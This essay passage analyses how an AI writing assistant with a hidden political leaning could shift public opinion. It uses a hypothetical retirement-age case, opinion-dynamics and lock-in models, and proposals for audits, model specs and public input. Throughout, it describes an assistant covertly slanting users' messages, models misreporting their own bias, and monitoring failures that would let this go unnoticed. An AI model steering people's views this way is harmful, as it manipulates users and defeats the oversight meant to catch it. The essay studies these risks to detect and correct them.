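In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the thesis would hold if AI systems reliably did what their users intended. People could ask their assistants where a policy was leading, learn that it would take away their power, and choose another. He thinks self-interest would be enough to make them do this, because shareholders and politicians don't want to lose power. He worries more that some people would use AI to take power from others.

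This remedy works poorly against a leaning that the user can't see. People ask for advice about things they already suspect, but the citizens in the retirement-age case only ask for tidier prose. Greenblatt finds it implausible that powerful people would fail to seek advice before somebody deluded them. But the drift changes their views through ordinary messages, before they have any question to ask.

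A suspicious citizen could ask the assistant whether it slants her messages. It might give the wrong answer without any intent to deceive, because models' stated opinions only loosely match the leanings of their edits. Another company's assistant might have the same leaning and fail to flag it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) finds that people are harder to persuade when they see a model as biased, but this only protects people who notice the bias.

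An assistant with a hidden leaning can do well by the usual standard of faithfulness, since the writers read its edits and approve of them. A defender of the remedy can say that the assistant isn't faithful if "faithful" means free of unwanted leanings on every subject, but then the remedy assumes that someone has already solved the problem.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the thesis, drew a related reply. One reader compared an AI that acts as an extension of its user to prosthetic legs, rather than to a sedan chair carried by other people. But someone whose prosthetic leg pulled to the left would notice when she missed the doorway. A writer whose assistant skewed her writing would get no such signal, because her friends' replies come through the same assistant.

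Even an assistant completely loyal to each user might not stop the drift. Suppose it tells a user about its leaning and offers to remove it, though this would make its prose slightly clumsier. She declines, because she wants to write well and her own messages barely affect the national average. A loyal assistant respects her choice. If everyone chooses as she does, average support still moves to 56, although most of them might have preferred a rule that removed the leaning for everyone. In the same discussion, one of Kulveit's co-authors suggests more generally that loyal AI representatives might still fail to solve collective action problems, but isn't certain of it.

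It can also be unclear what loyalty requires. Another participant in the debate about Kulveit and colleagues' paper proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that only satisfies people's preferences won't make them wiser. When a choice involves a trade-off, an AI can change what someone prefers by making one consequence more vivid. For example, a voter may support a higher retirement age if her assistant mentions payroll taxes first, but not if it starts with bricklayers' bad knees. In either case, the assistant can be accurate and then do exactly what she asks.

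Greenblatt's remedy is more promising when people are deciding whether to delegate to AI. A plan to hand pensions to an AI agency is public, and a voter has an obvious reason to ask how she could reverse it. Good advice would help her, unless the adviser leans towards trusting AI.

### Opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster with little opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, form movements and counter-movements, and sometimes change course abruptly, as they have with earlier technologies.

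This objection is strong where people lose jobs, income or political rights, because they notice such losses and organise against them. It is weaker against drift, because a citizen whose support has risen from 50 to 56 doesn't miss her old opinion, and her friends appear to agree with her in their messages.

Unlike the process described in the disempowerment thesis, this drift is limited by the weight people keep giving to their original views. That limit would weaken if a new generation grew up with average support already at 56. The same assistant would then move average support to about 61, and to about 64 in the generation after that.

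## Whether the drift can be noticed and reversed

Under several definitions, whether the retirement-age case counts as loss of control depends on what people can still do about it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so a drift that fades once the company fixes its assistant would not qualify. Chin and colleagues hold that being in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A drift that nobody can detect breaks that loop, even if it would be easy to reverse. Apollo Research measures persistence only by how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

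### Separating the assistant's effect from everything else

Polls can show that opinion has moved. If individual views vary by about 25 points, two polls of 1,000 people each can detect a change of a little over two points. They would detect the rise from 50 to 56, but would probably miss the 1.6-point change the simple model predicts for a more stubborn population.

The cause is much harder to find, because during the same years the population ages, a minister campaigns for the reform, and a pension fund runs short of money. To say that the assistant added six points, someone has to know what support would have been without it, and once everybody uses the assistant, there are no non-users left to compare with.

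The Reddit study by Wang and colleagues had this problem, because ChatGPT became public on a single day, 30 November 2022. They measured how comments changed between the three months before the release and the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. This removes seasonal patterns but not the effects of events particular to that year, such as the US midterm elections three weeks before the release. So they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had arrived three weeks, six months or a year earlier, and found no polarisation at those dates. That is fair evidence against the election as the cause, though something else could have happened in December. Their data also show a swing to the right in the third week after the release, which they attribute to a congressional committee's referral of Donald Trump for prosecution.

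A better comparison would be between people who have the assistant and people who lack it during the same period. A company could release it in some regions months before others, as cable companies happened to do with Fox News. It could also withhold an update from a random group of users. Researchers could compare regions that use different assistants, but this works only if the regions are otherwise alike and the assistants lean differently.

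Holding back individual users is the easiest of these for a company, but it could be badly misleading. In the opinion model, an edit changes what the writer's friends read, not what the writer thinks. A citizen whose messages go out unedited still reads everyone else's edited ones, so her views drift as far as theirs. The company would find no difference between the two groups and conclude that its assistant doesn't affect opinion, even though the whole country had moved by about six points. The test would catch only a direct effect on writers, like the one the typing experiments found.

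The company should therefore withhold the assistant from whole communities whose members mostly write to one another. Some influence would still pass between communities. Suppose one of two equally large regions has the assistant, and people in each give 10% of their attention to the other region. With stubbornness at 0.3, average support settles at 55.3 in the region with the assistant and 51.6 in the region without it. This difference of 3.7 points understates the assistant's full effect, which would be 6.4 points if everyone had it.

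Withdrawing an assistant could also show whether people's posts and opinions return to where they were, if someone recorded them beforehand. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that LinkedIn, for example, has dropped its tool for improving posts.

Records of how models answered in the past are rare. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that researchers can't find out what a model would have answered last year to a question that nobody asked it then. Companies sometimes change models without announcing it, many answers disappear when the user closes the page, and memory features give different users different answers. Metaxa and Engler want researchers to ask models the same questions every day or week and save the answers.

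AI Watchman, a project by Metaxa and Engler, audits AI models weekly on hundreds of topics. In 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, the project recorded a rise in how often GPT-5 refused prompts about abortion. The rate was back to normal a week later, so a single audit in another month would have missed the change. Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know what caused it. They also found that each prompt must be repeated 15 to 25 times for a reliable result, which becomes expensive across many models and languages.

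In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that methods to detect or measure the combined social effects of weakened individual autonomy "are lacking", and that researchers had little access to data on how people really use chatbots. Progress since then has mostly been in studying the models. In August, Metaxa and Engler still described regular monitoring as being at an early stage. This monitoring records what models write, not what the public comes to think. The platform study that Tsirtsis and colleagues want is feasible, but the companies best placed to run it are also the ones its findings could harm most.

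### Polls that pass through the same model

The people who would normally notice a drift may themselves rely on the assistant. According to Tsirtsis and colleagues, media outlets use language models to spot trends and write copy, and policymakers use them for research and summaries. Some researchers are also using AI to measure opinion. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) is about polling AI agents to gauge public opinion on data-centre projects. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an AI interviewer asks a participant for their opinions, then promises to do its best to represent them.

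Suppose pollsters in the retirement-age case ask open questions and let the assistant summarise the answers, with its usual pull towards 70. True support of 50 then appears as 54, and true support of 56 appears as 59. If the pollsters use the assistant throughout, they record a rise of five points instead of six, which is roughly the right trend, but they overstate the level of support each time.

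The error is worse if the pollsters change methods partway. A result of 50 counted by hand, followed by 59 counted with AI assistance, looks like a rise of nine points. If the company corrects the messaging assistant but the pollsters keep the old version, opinion could return to 50 while the polls still showed 54, and the correction would appear to have partly failed. A plain questionnaire with numbered answers avoids these errors, so the country should keep at least one long-running survey in which no AI model writes the questions, conducts the interviews or summarises the answers.

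### What happens when the assistant stops

Suppose the company removes the leaning completely. In the opinion model, the gap between current support and the original 50 then shrinks in every round of discussion:

$$\text{gap}(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\times \text{gap}(t).$$

With stubbornness λ at 0.3, each round leaves 0.7 of the previous gap. The 6.4-point gap shrinks to 4.5, then 3.1, 2.2, 1.5 and, after five rounds, 1.1. People keep repeating to each other the views they picked up while using the assistant, but in each round they also give 30% weight to their original views.

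Recovery is slower than the drift. Five rounds with the assistant produce about 94% of the eventual shift, while five rounds without it undo 83%. The populations that drift furthest also recover most slowly. At a stubbornness of 0.1, support rises by 12.9 points, and 7.6 points of that rise remain five rounds after the assistant is removed.

The recovery in this calculation follows from the model's assumption that each person has an innate opinion that never changes. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) describes this opinion as "fixed over time". Under that assumption, a population returns to its old average after any disturbance, whatever the cause, so the calculation can't show whether real citizens would go back to 50.

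Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks*, report the traditional assumption that outside conditions in a group's past formed its members' innate opinions. That assumption makes the recovery less plausible. If someone first takes an interest in pensions after ten years of edited messages, the assistant is part of that past, and her innate opinion is more likely to be 56 than 50.

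If people are equally stubborn and equally influential, average support settles at the average of their original opinions after the assistant stops. That average therefore depends on how many of them formed those opinions under the drift.

| Citizens whose first opinion was 56.4 instead of 50 | Where support settles after the correction |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| A quarter | 51.6 |
| Half | 53.2 |
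| All | 56.4 |

If a company removed its assistant's leaning within a year, hardly any of the drift would remain. After a generation, the correction would prevent further drift but leave most of what had already happened in place.

Adults can also acquire new starting points. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain of discussions in which people's final opinions in one discussion become their original opinions in the next. Other researchers have used such chains to describe the climate negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. If each election campaign in the retirement-age case is a new discussion, and support drifts to 56 during one campaign, the next campaign starts from 56. Removing the assistant between campaigns would then leave support at that level.

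Even so, the drift might not last. In this version of the chain, a vote follows each discussion, and anyone whose view is too far from the result refuses to compromise in the next discussion. In an example with five people, one starts at the top of a 100-point scale and four at the bottom. Without the votes they would eventually agree on 20, but with them they agree on about 71, because the lone dissenter refuses to compromise while the others give way. In the same way, a minority that resisted the drift could pull the country back, or a minority that welcomed it could pull the country further along. These are mathematical results, and nobody has shown that voters behave like this.

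### The lock-in hypothesis

The assistant's pull has so far stayed at 70 regardless of what people wrote. But real companies train new models on human text and feedback, and models have already influenced some of both. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could entrench a set of beliefs until the alternatives become marginal or disappear.

In one mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person gathers her own imprecise evidence, and an AI adviser combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result. Each person treats the broadcast as independent evidence, though it already contains her own earlier belief, so she counts that belief twice. The adviser then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

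Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief, and *h* the weight each person gives to the adviser's. The group locks in a false belief when

$$n \times a \times h > 1.$$

Below that threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. Above it, confidence multiplies each round while evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so new evidence soon counts for almost nothing. A group of 100 people is above the threshold if *a* and *h* both exceed 0.1.

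Qiu and colleagues caution that trust tends to fall as a group grows, since a poll of millions may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. Having millions of users may therefore not make the threshold as easy to cross as it looks. If the adviser divides one unit of trust equally among its *n* users, *a* is 1/*n* and the condition becomes *h* > 1. People would then have to trust the adviser more than themselves, which is a much stronger assumption.

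The model requires a question with a true answer, so it covers when a pension fund will run out of money but not when people ought to retire. The lock-in is also less permanent than the name suggests. In the equations, each person keeps a private estimate based only on her own evidence and combines it afresh with the adviser's message in every round. If everyone stopped listening to the adviser, they would return to their private estimates, which grow more accurate over time. So this model, too, assumes that something in people's minds stays untouched. It supports fears of a permanent change only if the loop never stops or people lose track of what they knew for themselves.

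Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played members of the public with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played a trusted authority that could see all their views. The group converged near one end of the opinion scale on each of four topics. For example, its average opinion on whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg damaged her legacy by not retiring began near the middle and finished around 0.9 out of 1.

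The simulated people received no outside evidence and updated their beliefs according to a level of trust the researchers had set. The same model also played both them and the authority, so a shared leaning could have produced some of the convergence without any feedback.

The team looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall faster after each switch to a new model version, because newer versions have learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches the team could test.

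Other results were weaker. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the team followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred.

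The retirement-age case has a further gap, because people can write about a narrower range of ideas without changing their minds, and a population can move from 50 to 56 while its views stay as varied as before. WildChat provides some evidence of a feedback loop, but not of a permanent shift in opinion. The team suggests that AI companies test the loop properly with randomised trials, or that outside researchers build a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for only some users.

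### Audits and developers' rules

A lean in an assistant's edits is easier to detect than a shift in a country's opinion. If single edits vary by about 15 points, a hundred test messages would usually reveal an average push of four points. A regulator could then demand a correction without waiting for proof that public opinion has moved. By the time that proof exists, new voters may have formed their first views.

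Outside researchers can run such tests, but they can't make a company act on the results. Metaxa and Engler expect some companies to use the courts to discourage researchers, as some social media companies did, and want legislators to protect this research. Personalisation is another obstacle, since an auditor using an account with no history may not receive the edits that a citizen gets after years of conversations.

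An auditor also needs a standard. The standard for edits is simple, because the assistant should leave the writer's view unchanged. Answers to political questions have no such simple standard, and companies have chosen different aims. Metaxa and Engler report that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, seeks "political even-handedness" and has open-sourced its automated test for this, while OpenAI aims for objectivity. They also cite research in which optimising models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias, so a company may have to choose between looking neutral and being accurate.

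Developers' general rules address influence on users more directly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. One of its five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that secretly pulls everyone's messages towards 70 works against human agency. Another value, harm minimisation, includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

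The model acts on one message at a time, and changing one "may" to "will" has almost no foreseeable effect. Any harm comes from making the same change millions of times. A rule can catch this only if someone applies it to the model's habits as a whole, and the company is best placed to do that.

The editing experiments showed that writing a value down doesn't guarantee the behaviour either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new spec much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. A slight push inside an otherwise helpful edit is one such case. Röttger and colleagues suggest that changing the models could be a practical remedy if developers can show that targeted changes reduce particular distortions.

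### Variety and public input

If many assistants leaned in different directions, their effects would partly cancel out. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a related idea by splitting a fixed set of training data among a growing number of models and retraining them on their own output ten times. Performance stayed higher for longer with a greater variety of models than with a single dominant one. The experiment measured the models' performance and did not examine public beliefs.

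Variety could also come from models that adapt to each user. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated writers and models that learned from each other, and found that stronger personalisation preserved more variety of language in the long run. All the writers moved towards the same point at first, because their personal models began as identical copies, but they could later drift back towards their own preferences. Qiu and colleagues, however, think personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Small ones would still improve the national average if their errors differ, though a citizen inside one may be no better off.

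Competition authorities could promote variety by keeping the market open, and platforms could let members choose which model edits their posts. Neither measure would help much as long as the models lean the same way.

The public could also help decide how models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few" in favour of AI that more people can help shape. In the retirement-age case, the company might survey the country regularly and set the assistant's neutral point to the average answer.

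This would work well before any drift, since the neutral point would be 50 and the average would stay there. After the drift, the first survey would show 56. If people still kept their original opinions, support would fall to about 52 with the new setting, and later surveys would bring it closer to 50. But if their original opinions had also moved to 56, every survey would show 56 and the assistant would keep the country there, so public input that begins too late can preserve a drift.

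### Whose control a correction restores

| Correction | Who could apply it | What could stop it from working |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of edits | Researchers and regulators | The company ignores the result or restricts access |
| Changes to training or instructions | The company, or any firm that runs its own copy of an open model | It has no wish to act, or the leaning survives |
| A variety of models | Competition authorities, platforms and users | The models share a leaning |
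| Public input | The company or parliament | The drift has already shaped the public's answers |

Suppose the company finds and removes the leaning on its own initiative, and support returns to 50. The country gets the debate it would have had without the assistant. But Chin and colleagues stress that control belongs to someone in particular, and here the company sensed the problem, decided what to do and intervened. The public benefits from the correction but can't make the company do the same next time.

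The citizens themselves would have more control if a body that answers to them could order the tests, publish the results and require a correction. The EU's audit and data-access rules for large platforms provide some of these powers, but they may not cover slanted edits and would do little about copies of open models that people run on their own computers.

A rule that an assistant's edits must not change a writer's view applies equally to shifts in either direction, and an inspector can enforce it without having an opinion on the retirement age. For edits, this answers the objection to such a body that no government should decide what citizens ought to think about pensions.
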